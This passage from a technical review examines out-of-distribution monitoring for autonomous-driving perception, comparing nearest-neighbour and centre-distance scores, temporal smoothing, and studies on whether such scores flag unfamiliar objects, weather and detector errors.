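The noise figures are correct only if errors in successive frames are independent. Often they aren't, because the same odd reflection may last for many frames, so the real benefit is smaller. At 30 miles an hour, a time constant of 0.32 seconds adds about 4 metres to the stopping distance. For comparison, Vassilev and colleagues calculated a stopping distance of 25.55 metres from that speed on a dry road.

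Smoothing delays an alarm most when the score rises only slightly above the threshold. If a dog raises a region's score from 0.3 to 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, the smoothed score with *a* = 0.1 crosses it after 7 frames, in which time a car at 30 metres a second travels 7 metres. If darkness in a tunnel raises the whole-frame score from 0.30 to 0.45 and the threshold is 0.43, the alarm takes 20 frames.

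Smoothing can suppress an alarm. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used features from a pretrained network to measure the distance from a robot's camera images to the closest of several reference images. Over four steps, as the robot grasped an object, the distance rose from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, crossing the threshold of 0.409 at the last step. With *a* = 0.1, the smoothed value at that step would have been only 0.348, below the threshold.

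Yang and colleagues used a different rule in a driving simulator running at 20 frames a second. Their monitor raised an alarm only if at least five of the last five or ten frames looked unfamiliar. Rain or fog thickened gradually during each drive. For heavy rain, the average delay was less than half a window, and the monitor missed at most 2 of 74 drives. It detected all 27 foggy drives, but 5 to 11 windows late on average, or at least a quarter of a second. The monitor compared whole images by local brightness, contrast and structure, so the delays for keypoint descriptors could be quite different.

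A median over the last five frames suits isolated spikes better. It removes the spike caused by a reflection that lasts one or two frames, and responds to a lasting change after three. It does not help with slower fluctuations, which require exponential smoothing or one of the sequential tests used to set alarm thresholds.

Smoothing regional scores needs more care, because objects move across the image. If the dog spends six frames in one cell of a fixed grid, that cell's smoothed score, with *a* = 0.1, rises from 0.3 to 0.58, just short of the threshold of 0.6. The dog then moves into the next cell, where the smoothing starts again. Taking the highest regional score in each frame and then smoothing those values avoids this problem.

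## Whether the score rises on unfamiliar scenes and objects

A smooth score is useful only if it is higher for the dog or the foggy street than for an ordinary scene. Nearest-neighbour distance has been higher for unknown objects when the descriptors came from a transformer, but mostly not when the features came from convolutional networks. For weather and whole scenes, most of the good results come from other distance measures, and some come from tests that a monitor could pass just by recognising which camera took the image.

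### Unknown objects

*Far Away in the Deep Space*, by Galesso, Argus and Brox at the University of Freiburg, is the fullest test of nearest-neighbour distance on street scenes. Their networks perform semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on instead of drawing boxes around objects. Galesso and colleagues collected patch vectors from the training images and kept 100,000 as a reference set. They scored each patch of a new image by its mean Euclidean distance to the three nearest reference vectors, then enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the image. In a second version, they scaled the distance score and an uncertainty score computed from the network's class outputs to the same range, then added them.

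The studies used several public benchmarks. RoadAnomaly consists of 60 web photographs of animals, odd vehicles and other things that the 19 Cityscapes classes don't cover. SegmentMeIfYouCan extends it with two sets whose labels are mostly unpublished. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives their sizes as 110 images of varied anomalies and 442 of small obstacles. StreetHazards has 1,500 computer-generated test images with 250 kinds of unknown object, and its own training set. Fishyscapes Lost and Found contains images of lost cargo and other small objects on German roads.

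The table shows results for the combined score with a vision transformer. AP is the average precision for detecting unfamiliar pixels, and FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

| Benchmark | AP | FPR95 | Best AP of any other method compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 85.6% | 9.8% | 78.5% |
| StreetHazards | 46.2% | 14.9% | 30.2% |
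| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 88.9% | 11.4% | 86.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 62.2% | 8.9% | 55.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 72.7% | 1.4% | 87.1% |

The distance alone reached an AP of 85.8% and an FPR95 of 8.3% on RoadAnomaly, so the uncertainty score was not responsible for the result there.

These results were excellent at the time, but they still include many false alarms. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 3,600 patches, so an FPR95 of 9.8% means about 350 ordinary patches are flagged per frame. The monitor can detect a dog without flagging 95% of its pixels, so engineers could set a much higher threshold, but the benchmark figures don't show how many whole objects it would then miss.

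### Convolutional and transformer features

Galesso and colleagues ran the same procedure on four kinds of network. ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are convolutional, meaning they build features with small filters that slide over the image. ViT is a pure transformer, and MiT mixes the two designs. The table gives AP for each network's own uncertainty score and for nearest-neighbour distance alone.

| Network | RoadAnomaly, uncertainty | RoadAnomaly, distance | StreetHazards, uncertainty | StreetHazards, distance |
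|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 28.6% | 27.8% | 23.9% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 40.0% | 40.9% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| MiT-B2 | 69.6% | 72.6% | 16.1% | 37.3% |
| ViT-S | 56.4% | 79.5% | 18.2% | 45.7% |

Nearest-neighbour search did worse than the network's own uncertainty score with ResNet50, but far better with ViT-S. According to Galesso and colleagues, the Fishyscapes team had already tried a nearest-neighbour method with other features, and most of the baselines outperformed it.

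ConvNeXt-T labelled ordinary Cityscapes images more accurately than ViT-S, with a mean overlap of 81% between its labels and the correct ones, compared with 72%. But its descriptors achieved only about half the AP of ViT-S's on unknown objects, so an engineer who chose between the two networks by labelling accuracy would have picked the worse one for detecting such objects.

Part of the explanation is that a transformer divides its vectors into groups of numbers, called heads, and computes each group separately. Galesso and colleagues kept the vector length at 384 and varied the number of heads. AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 45% with one head to 80% with six. Dividing ConvNeXt's features into three groups in a similar way raised its AP from 31% to 44%. They connect these gains to the difficulty of comparing distances in many dimensions, and found that ConvNeXt, unlike ViT, also did better with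 shorter vectors.

The choice of layer also matters. The best transformer descriptors were the "keys", intermediate vectors that the network uses to compute how relevant patches are to one another. For a larger ViT, keys gave an AP of 85.4%, compared with 71.6% for the patch vectors that a block outputs. For MiT, the figures were 76.0% and 48.6%.

Scaling these vectors to length 1 made the results worse. Cosine distance, which ignores length, gave an AP of 80.7% and an FPR95 of 13.9%, compared with 85.8% and 8.3% for Euclidean distance on the unscaled vectors. Sun and colleagues found the opposite for whole-image vectors, where scaling was essential, so engineers should test both.

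In the Freiburg results, features from DINO, a transformer that learned from general photographs without labels, reached an AP of 67.8% on RoadAnomaly, while features from the same type of transformer trained to segment Cityscapes reached 85.4%. This counts against the expectation that a separately pretrained network would be the safer choice for new objects, at least if the detector is itself a transformer. A separate network may still be safer for a convolutional detector, since DINO did much better than either convolutional network's own features.

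All the segmentation networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many animals, so some of their ability to separate a sheep from a road may come from that pretraining. A detector trained only on street images might have less useful features.

None of these networks is an object detector. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes an equivalent method for detectors. It stores one vector, scaled to length 1, for each object that the detector found in the training set. The score of a new box is the distance from its vector to the *k*-th nearest stored vector. Unlike the Freiburg method, this method can't flag a dog if the detector didn't draw a box around it.

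### Reference-set size, speed and small objects

If each patch is 16 pixels wide, the 2,975 Cityscapes training images contain about 24 million patches, so a reference set of 100,000 keeps 0.4% of them. Galesso and colleagues also tried 1,000 and 10,000 vectors, and a million chosen at random. Accuracy was still rising at a million, but the search required too much computation to be attractive. With enough vectors, random selection did nearly as well as coreset selection. Using more than three neighbours reduced accuracy.

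They timed the exact search on a desktop graphics card, an RTX 2080 Ti, for images of 1280 by 720 pixels. ResNet50 was the slowest and MiT the fastest, while ConvNeXt and ViT took the same time. The order follows from the amount of arithmetic:

| Network | Patches per image | Numbers per vector | Multiply-adds per image, 100,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3,600 | 1,024 | 369 billion |
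| ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S | 3,600 | 384 | 138 billion |
| MiT-B2 | 920 | 512 | 47 billion |

With ViT-S, ten images a second would need about 1.4 trillion multiply-adds per second. This is a heavy load, but far below the 32 trillion calculated earlier for a full set of SIFT descriptors.

Very small objects are the method's main weakness. On the obstacle images, its AP was 72.7%, compared with 81.5% for a method designed for road obstacles and 87.1% for one trained with example anomalies. On Lost and Found it had the best AP, but flagged more ordinary pixels than several other methods. Galesso and colleagues attribute this weakness to the coarse grid of patches. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a box 30 centimetres high at a distance of 50 metres is 6 pixels high. It fills a small part of one 16-pixel patch, and the rest is familiar asphalt. The car would get a clear signal only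 at about 19 metres, when the box is as tall as the patch.

### Newer results on the same benchmarks

Other methods have since achieved better results. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks published results on RoadAnomaly and puts OodDINO first, with an AP of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%. The Freiburg method is fourth. The three methods above it all need additional training, whereas nearest-neighbour search uses the segmentation network as it is.

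*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8% and an FPR95 of 2.9% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomalies. These figures come from the public validation images, so they are not directly comparable with the Freiburg result on the secret test images. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 96.8% and an FPR95 of 12.9% on RoadAnomaly. This FPR95 is worse than the older Freiburg figure. None of the three papers tests on StreetHazards, where the Freiburg AP of 46.2% left the most room for improvement.

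*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* also concludes that distance-based scores do poorly in complex street scenes. Its example, the Mahalanobis distance to a centre, stayed below 15 out of 100 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomalies when measured by F1*, which counts whole objects instead of pixels. The conclusion doesn't extend to nearest-neighbour distance, which did well on the same benchmark.

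### Rain, dusk and night

For weather and time of day, the question changes from which patch is strange to whether the whole image is. Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation*, trained a convolutional network, ResNet-18, to tell every training image apart from every other. It turns each image into a vector of 128 numbers with length 1. They then fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the equivalent of a Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, to the training vectors. The density of a new vector *v* is

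*p(v) = C · exp(κ μᵀv)*

where *μ* is the average direction, *κ* describes how tightly the vectors cluster around it, and *C* is a constant. The density depends on the image only through *μᵀv*, the cosine of the angle between *v* and the average. Ranking images by this likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by distance to a single centre, and involves no neighbours.

The familiar images were 12,454 clear daytime frames from BDD100K, a large set of US driving images. For comparison, Ranjbar and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and used its reconstruction error as the score.

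| Unfamiliar condition | Test frames | AUROC, distance to centre | AUROC, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | 396 | 75.7% | 61.2% |
| Dusk or dawn | 778 | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| Night | 3,929 | 80.4% | 78.0% |

An AUROC of 75.7% means that the score puts about a quarter of the pairs of rainy and clear frames in the wrong order, which is too many for an alarm on single frames. Some of the errors are in the labels, since some frames labelled rainy look clear and vice versa.

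In another test, Ranjbar and colleagues removed every image with a pedestrian from a smaller training set and treated pedestrians as the novelty. AUROC was 72.6%, and it rose to 79.2% when the network also received neighbouring frames and the driver's actions, such as turning or slowing down. The gain is probably because drivers behave differently around pedestrians. Streets with pedestrians also tend to have more shops, crossings and parked cars, so the score may have responded to the kind of street rather than to the people in it.

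### Stored images as memories

Yang and colleagues kept actual training images, which they call memories. Their algorithm stores a random training image, drops all others within a set distance of it, and repeats this until it has stored or dropped every image. It then swaps images in and out to bring the stored ones closer to the rest. This reduced 4,488 simulated images to 145 with a tight distance limit or 36 with a loose one. The algorithm compares images using structural similarity, a hand-crafted measure based on brightness, contrast and pattern in matching windows of two images.

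The familiar drives took place by day in at most light rain, with a car ahead. The unfamiliar ones changed one of these conditions.

| Test drives | Errors with 145 stored images | Errors with 36 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 false alarms in 26 | 1 false alarm in 26 |
| Heavy rain | 2 of 74 missed | 0 or 1 of 74 missed, depending on the alarm window |
| Night | 0 of 27 missed | 0 of 27 missed |
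| Fog | 0 of 27 missed | 0 of 27 missed |
| Bike ahead instead of a car | 0 of 27 missed | 2 of 27 missed |

The simulated car had learned to brake only for cars, and it hit the bike in all 27 bike drives. With 145 stored images, the monitor raised an alarm before every collision. It took about 20 milliseconds per frame, or 6 with a smaller set of images. The monitor can show the closest stored image and highlight the region that differs, so an engineer can see why the alarm went off.

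These error rates are probably too low. Yang and colleagues chose the settings by experiment and reported some of those that performed best. They saw no false alarms in 26 drives, but that is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 11% per drive. Structural similarity compares windows at the same position in two images, which suits a simulator where one vehicle is straight ahead. On a real street, bends and parked vans change those windows, so 145 images would hardly be enough.

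Mao, Jhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Enhanced Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used the same simulator, CARLA, with learned features. They computed the cosine similarity between an image's vector and the average vector of clear noon images. They evaluated detection with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar images caught. Half of the test images were unfamiliar, so a monitor that flagged every image would score 66.7.

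With features from the convolutional network ResNet-50, F1 was 95.6 at night, 95.8 for a defocused lens and 82.0 in fog. It was 66.6 in both rain and very bright light, no better than flagging everything. With a vision transformer, F1 fell to 67.6 at night and rose slightly to 70.1 in rain. The transformer's advantage on unknown objects evidently doesn't extend to changes in lighting, at least when the score is the distance to a centre.

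### Pretrained vision models as monitors

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, ran the broadest comparison. They took 19 pretrained image encoders, extracted one vector per image, and used five ways of measuring how well a new vector fits the training data. Their familiar images were mostly from Cityscapes. (They also mention an earlier attempt, DeepRoad, a 2018 framework that uses generative networks to test driving systems and validate their inputs. They criticise the group of methods it belongs to as tied to one network, dependent on examples of the expected shift, or expensive to compute.)

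The best combination paired the encoder of Grounding DINO with a normalising flow. Grounding DINO is a detector that finds objects from text descriptions, and the normalising flow is a second network that estimates the density of the training vectors. One baseline was nearest-neighbour distance on features from a ResNet50 segmentation network. In the table, FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

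| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, nearest neighbour | FPR95, nearest neighbour | AUROC, Grounding DINO with flow | FPR95, Grounding DINO with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 0.68 | 78% | 0.95 | 16% |
| Cityscapes with inserted objects | 0.49 | 91% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Cityscapes with dense simulated fog | 0.57 | 88% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Cityscapes with simulated rain | 0.42 | 94% | 1.00 | 2% |

This AUROC of 0.42 is the worst result for nearest-neighbour distance in any of the driving studies. It means that rainy images tended to lie closer to the training data than clear ones did, which fits the earlier observation that a network's features can shrink or level off on damaged images. But Schmidt and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.851 from nearest-neighbour distance on foggy Cityscapes images, with a different network and other fog settings. Fog detection therefore depends heavily on the features,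 and a single nearest-neighbour result is hard to interpret without knowing which features were used.

The comparison also changes the features and the distance at the same time. Keser and colleagues did not run a nearest-neighbour search on the pretrained encoders' vectors, which would have separated the two effects. The closest they came was the average cosine similarity to all training images. This is also a distance to a centre, because it equals the dot product of the new vector, scaled to length 1, with the average of the scaled training vectors. Engineers can compute that average once in advance, so the score needs no search, although Keser and colleagues describe it as too slow for real-time use.

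The choice of distance mattered as much as the choice of encoder. With the same Grounding DINO vectors, the average similarity accepted 83% of the images with inserted objects as familiar, a mixture of Gaussians accepted 58%, and the flow accepted 2%. The flow's figures somewhat overstate its performance, because pairing it with Grounding DINO gave the best result on the test data out of 95 combinations of encoder and distance.

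DINOv2, the general-purpose transformer described earlier, was poor at detecting weather. Its large version with a flow accepted 70% of the densely foggy images, which is consistent with the earlier doubt about how sensitive such models are to blur and lighting.

All the encoders were fast enough for at least occasional checks. On a data-centre graphics card, Grounding DINO's larger encoder processed 16 full-size images a second, and the fastest encoders processed about 64.

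### When a test rewards recognising the camera

Some of the best-looking results come from comparing one dataset with another. Keser and colleagues tested Cityscapes against the Indian Driving Dataset and against the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle images, and most encoders made no errors at the 95% threshold. The researchers attribute this to new objects appearing in new conditions, which makes the images more unusual. But the images also come from different cameras, with different lenses, colour processing and compression, so a monitor could separate them perfectly without detecting any unusual objects.

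In a made-up example, ordinary frames from the car's own camera, A, have a mean score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Another camera, B, adds 0.10 to every score, and an unknown object adds only 0.01.

| Test frames | Mean score | AUROC against ordinary frames from camera A |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown object, camera B | 0.41 | Almost 1.00 |
| Ordinary street, camera B | 0.40 | Almost 1.00 |
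| Unknown object, camera A | 0.31 | 0.64 |

A study that reports only the first row would seem to show near-perfect detection of unknown objects. On the road the camera doesn't change, so performance would match the third row. Studies can avoid this problem by including the second row as a control, or by taking familiar and unfamiliar images from the same camera.

Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, ran an extreme version of this test. They used cropped road users from two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, as familiar images and ImageNet photographs as unfamiliar ones, and scored each image by its distance to the centre of the most likely class. They acknowledge that ImageNet may include cars. The test would label such a car unfamiliar, so a low score that correctly reflected its similarity to other cars would count as an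 error, while a high score caused by the style of the photograph would count as a success.

A new camera is a real covariate shift, and a detector may well do worse with it, so it is reasonable for a monitor to react to it. But that reaction isn't evidence that the score rises on unfamiliar objects such as dogs or unfamiliar conditions such as fog.

Results vary more in better-controlled tests. For weather, the best evidence comes from ACDC, a dataset that pairs each image taken in bad conditions with one of the same place in clear conditions. Keser and colleagues used the clear images as the familiar data, which kept the dataset and the places roughly constant. Grounding DINO with a flow accepted 2% to 8% of the fog, night and snow images as familiar, but 35% of the rain images, most of which show wet roads after rain. It accepted almost no images with simulated drops on the lens, so it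 responds much more to a disturbed view than to the weather itself.

Inserting unknown objects into Cityscapes images keeps the camera and street the same, but the image generator that drew the objects may have left traces that a monitor can detect. On Lost and Found, which has real objects and resembles Cityscapes in country and recording conditions, the error rises from 2% to 16%. Its streets are different, however, and scoring its frames without any lost objects would show how much the location contributes.

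The Freiburg tests give stronger evidence that the score responds to unfamiliar objects and not only to a change of camera. Familiar and unfamiliar pixels come from the same photographs, so a score that responded only to the camera would rise for both and could not distinguish them. On RoadAnomaly, the reference vectors came from Cityscapes and the test images from the web, yet the distance still distinguished the unknown objects. With transformer keys, the distance clearly responds to the type of object.

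The evidence on new cities is much weaker. The Indian Driving Dataset changes the country, camera, traffic and weather together, so the perfect scores on it don't show whether a monitor would detect that a car had moved from Munich to Madrid. A better test would drive the same car, with the same camera, through a city missing from the training set.

### Hand-crafted descriptors

None of these studies uses SIFT, ORB or a similar local descriptor to compare road images with a driving detector's training set, so the evidence for using hand-crafted descriptors this way is indirect.

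The most encouraging evidence is the simulator study by Yang and colleagues, in which structural similarity, a hand-crafted measure like SIFT, detected night, fog and bikes. But structural similarity compares whole images and, unlike a plain search over SIFT descriptors, accounts for brightness, contrast and position. The matching tests of Heinly and colleagues suggest that a SIFT-based score might still rise at night.

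SIFT looks less promising for unknown objects. The SIFT-based method of Bodesheim and colleagues did poorly even on ordinary photographs of single objects. *Far Away in the Deep Space* reports results for the first stage of convolutional networks, the part most like SIFT. Nearest-neighbour distance on first-stage features gave an AP of about 17% on RoadAnomaly for both ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T. The third stage gave 26% and 33% respectively in the same test, and transformer keys gave 85%. SIFT might do somewhat better or worse than a network's first stage, but it is unlikely to come close to the transformer. Running SIFT on a fixed grid through the Freiburg procedure, with 100,000 reference descriptors and the same 60 photographs, would test this with little effort.

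## Whether the score predicts the detector's mistakes

A high score on a frame with fog or a dog is useful only if the detector also tends to fail on such frames. A frame can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases. The table shows what happens in each case if a monitor raises an alarm on every unfamiliar frame and no others.

| Frame | Detector | Driving example | Result |
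|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Right | Finds a pedestrian on a crossing in clear daylight | No alarm, and none needed |
| Familiar | Wrong | Misses a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van on the same street | No alarm, although the detector failed |
| Unfamiliar | Right | Finds every pedestrian in light fog | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar | Wrong | Misses a dog on the road | Useful alarm |

Even a score that recognised unfamiliar frames perfectly would give the wrong result for the half-hidden pedestrian and the light fog. How much this matters depends on how common such frames are. The driving studies below measure that only indirectly, because none of them compares nearest-neighbour distance with a detector's errors. Most use the distance to a centre, and some use no distance.

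### Unfamiliar inputs or errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions, regardless of how familiar the input is. Dario and colleagues base their doubts about out-of-distribution detection on this argument.

Part of the argument is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends, whereas it is much less ambiguous whether an answer is right or wrong. Guérin and colleagues brightened the small CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. If images at the first step count as out-of-distribution (OOD), a perfect OOD monitor rejects about four right answers for every wrong one. If they don't, the monitor accepts all the answers at that step, about a fifth of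 which are wrong.

They then simulated a perfect OOD monitor, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. They mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones, which showed new classes, had been blurred or brightened, or contained tiny changes designed to fool the classifier. Since they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could remove exactly those and count the classifier's errors on the rest. New classes should be the easiest case for the monitor, because every answer on an unfamiliar image is then wrong by definition. In at least half of those tests, it still missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more with the other kinds of unfamiliar image.

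The share of errors caught could be far lower on the road, because unfamiliar frames are rarer there than in these tests. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 frames are unfamiliar, and that the detector fails on half of them but on only 1% of the other 9,900. A perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, which flags all the unfamiliar frames and no others, would catch 50 errors and miss 99.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, none of them based on nearest neighbours. The monitors ranked differently on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs than on detecting errors, so a team that relied on OOD benchmarks could choose a monitor that is worse at catching errors.

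The usual reply is that engineers can't label errors in advance for conditions they have never seen. They can count the detector's mistakes in fog if they have labelled foggy images, but a monitor is largely meant for conditions that nobody thought to collect. Neither nearest-neighbour distance nor the monitors in Guérin and colleagues' experiments need examples of those conditions, since they all use only the training set. The disagreement is therefore about how to test a monitor, and the point of the reply is that good results on known errors may not carry over to new ones.

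*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) gives this warning some support. The study tested 24 monitors for image classifiers on nine kinds of threat, again including new classes and altered images. For each threat, the alarm threshold was chosen either with or without labelled examples of that threat. The thresholds worked best when the examples matched the threat in the test. Thresholds set with examples of the other eight threats worked no better than those set with familiar images alone, so blurred images, for instance, seem to be little help in setting a threshold for brightened ones.

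*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey, takes a position in between. It offers a second definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, as those to which the model cannot or does not want to generalise. Light fog would then not be OOD for a detector that copes with it. The words "does not want" allow for a manufacturer that wants a warning in any untested condition, even when the detector is right, because the manufacturer has no evidence that it will be right on the next frame.

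Guérin and colleagues seem right that the score should be tested against the detector's errors. Their critics also seem right that a car can compute how close an image is to the training data, but has no labels to identify errors while driving. Engineers can therefore build the score from that distance and test whether it predicts errors on labelled data from as many conditions as they can find.

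If the goal is to predict errors, the choice of reference set also changes. When Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor only to training images that the classifier got right, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with hardly any loss of precision. For a car, this would mean leaving out descriptors from labelled objects that the detector misses in its training images. Descriptors from the unlabelled dog in the earlier example would stay in the reference set, because without a label nobody knows that the detector missed it.

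### The Chalmers thesis with Volvo Cars

A master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), tested the link between distance and an object detector's errors. Chen and Wang worked with Volvo Cars and took all their street images from the simulator CARLA. They gathered 32,608 images with at least one labelled object from seven of CARLA's maps and trained YOLOv5s, a small version of a popular detector, to find ten classes such as cars, pedestrians and traffic lights. The detector's average precision over the classes was 94%, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the labelled object by at least half.

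Chen and Wang considered building the monitor on features from two networks with publicly available weights, but chose features from the backbone of their own trained detector instead.

The thesis's score, which it calls "bias", is the Euclidean distance from an image's features to the centre of the training data, not to the nearest training image. One passage in the methods chapter describes the score more loosely as the distance to the training data's "feature space", but the hypothesis and the results both refer to the centre.

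| Images | Distance to the centre |
|---|---|
| Town10, a simulated city centre | 180–200 |
| Town10 with added noise | Slightly higher, no range given |
| Other simulated towns | 220–260 |
| Irrelevant photographs | 260–280 |

The larger distances for the "other towns" in the table are not good evidence that the score detects a new town, because the detector had probably been trained on at least some of those towns. According to the methods chapter, the detector learned from all seven maps, but the results chapter treats only Town10 as training data. Chen and Wang most likely trained the detector on all seven towns but computed the centre from Town10 alone, though the thesis does not confirm this. The larger distances would then show only that the other towns look different from Town10.

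The irrelevant images are also a weak test. They are everyday photographs from the COCO collection, 500 for each of its more than 80 kinds of object, including people and cars. The training images are computer renderings, so the monitor could separate the two sets by style alone, much as other monitors could separate datasets by camera.

To relate distance to errors, Chen and Wang took 3,000 images from each town and added more than 20 levels of noise. Gaussian noise makes the picture grainy, and mosaic noise breaks it into coarse blocks. They measured performance by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the detected and true objects divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect detection scores 1.

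In every town and with both kinds of noise, IoU fell as distance rose. It fell more steeply with Gaussian noise than with mosaic noise, especially at small distances. The curves also differed between towns, so the same distance can correspond to quite different performance depending on the town and the type of image corruption.

A more basic difficulty is that adding noise both moves the features and harms the detector, so distance and IoU would change together even if distance did not otherwise predict errors. A monitor on the road has to identify which of two ordinary-looking frames contains a missed pedestrian. To test whether distance can do this, Chen and Wang would have had to compare images with the same amount of noise and check whether the more distant ones had more errors.

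They proposed an alarm threshold of 240, based on the distances in the table. As a check, they selected sets of noisy images at distances between 235 and 245 and removed those that the monitor flagged. Mean IoU rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354, which they report as an improvement of 24.6%. But both values are close to zero. Even on the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found almost nothing, so for noisy images a threshold of 240 is far too high. (Averaging over all classes may make the figures look worse than they are, if some classes rarely appear.)

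Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 210 would flag every clean image in the 220–260 range, including those from towns that were probably in the detector's training data. A distance of 240 could come from a clear image of a street in another town, where the detector works well, or from an image so noisy that the detector hardly works.

Chen and Wang warn that too strict a threshold would reject ordinary road scenes, and they list tests on real roads as future work. Their results support the conclusion that distance to a centre rises with image damage severe enough to ruin detection, but don't show that this distance can pick out the frames with errors.

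### Pixel errors on four driving datasets

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested a distance score against errors on real roads. They used three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, each of which outputs 19 numbers per pixel, one for each class. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from a pixel's 19 numbers to the centre of the outputs for correctly classified training pixels of the predicted class. It uses the network's outputs rather than its internal features, and again involves no neighbours.

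Henriksson and colleagues rejected all pixels beyond a chosen distance and examined the rest. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that remain, and risk is 1 minus the IoU on those pixels. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table shows the network that handled new data best. AUROC measures how well the distance separates misclassified pixels from correctly classified ones.

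| Test images | IoU before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation images | 81.0% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation images from Karlsruhe | 74.7% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2, south-east Germany | 68.8% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 57.5% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 57.3% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

On Cityscapes, rejecting just over 1% of the pixels lowers the risk from 19% to 15%. On the American images, reaching 15% would require rejecting more than 99% of the pixels, and keeping half of them would mean a risk of 28.6%.

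The distance is therefore worst at finding errors on the datasets where the network makes the most errors, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant to help in unfamiliar conditions. For one of the other networks, a stricter threshold even raised the risk on several datasets, because it removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

These results may be too pessimistic because the datasets differ in their labelling rules and camera positions as well as in location. Some BDD100K cameras don't point straight ahead. A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, so some of the "errors" could be disagreements about labels. KITTI-360, which follows the Cityscapes labelling rules, gave much better results.

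In another respect, these results are too optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image's own smallest and largest distances, a step they describe as infeasible for a system in operation. Nearest-neighbour distance on internal features might predict mistakes better than a distance on outputs, since it doesn't rely on the final class scores, but it would need the same test.

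### Accuracy over many images

Predicting average accuracy over thousands of images is easier than predicting a single error, because misjudgements of individual images partly cancel out. Hyundai can use such predictions to decide which images to label. In *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) studied a Hyundai segmentation network that marks lanes, road markings and vehicles in fisheye camera images.

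The study measured surprise as the Mahalanobis distance from each new pixel to the centre of its class, using class statistics computed in advance. An older version of surprise adequacy, based on density, suited the study's purpose better than DSA, the ratio of distances described earlier. However, it required comparing each new pixel with every stored training pixel of its class. The first part of the study used 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images, and a later part used 60,532 and 10,000.

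Kim and colleagues estimate that, at public prices, labelling every pixel in one second of video costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars if three people label each image. If the network performs well on unsurprising images, engineers can leave those unlabelled and still estimate its overall performance. Kim and colleagues report savings of up to 50% with negligible error in that estimate.

This is good evidence for using a distance to choose fleet images for labelling, but weaker evidence for using it as a warning on the road. Ten misjudged images among 2,186 barely change an average, but any one of them could contain a missed pedestrian. Kim and colleagues also expected noisy results for the area outside the road, where a dog about to run into the road would be. Their first labels lumped that area together as "void" because it has no consistent appearance.

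SafeML, another approach for groups of images, compares the distribution of new data with that of the training data. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist applied it to nuImages, a set of 93,000 labelled driving images with 23 classes. They cut out the labelled objects and trained a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to classify them. For each class, they computed five statistical distances between the training and test images. These included the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, and the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between them.

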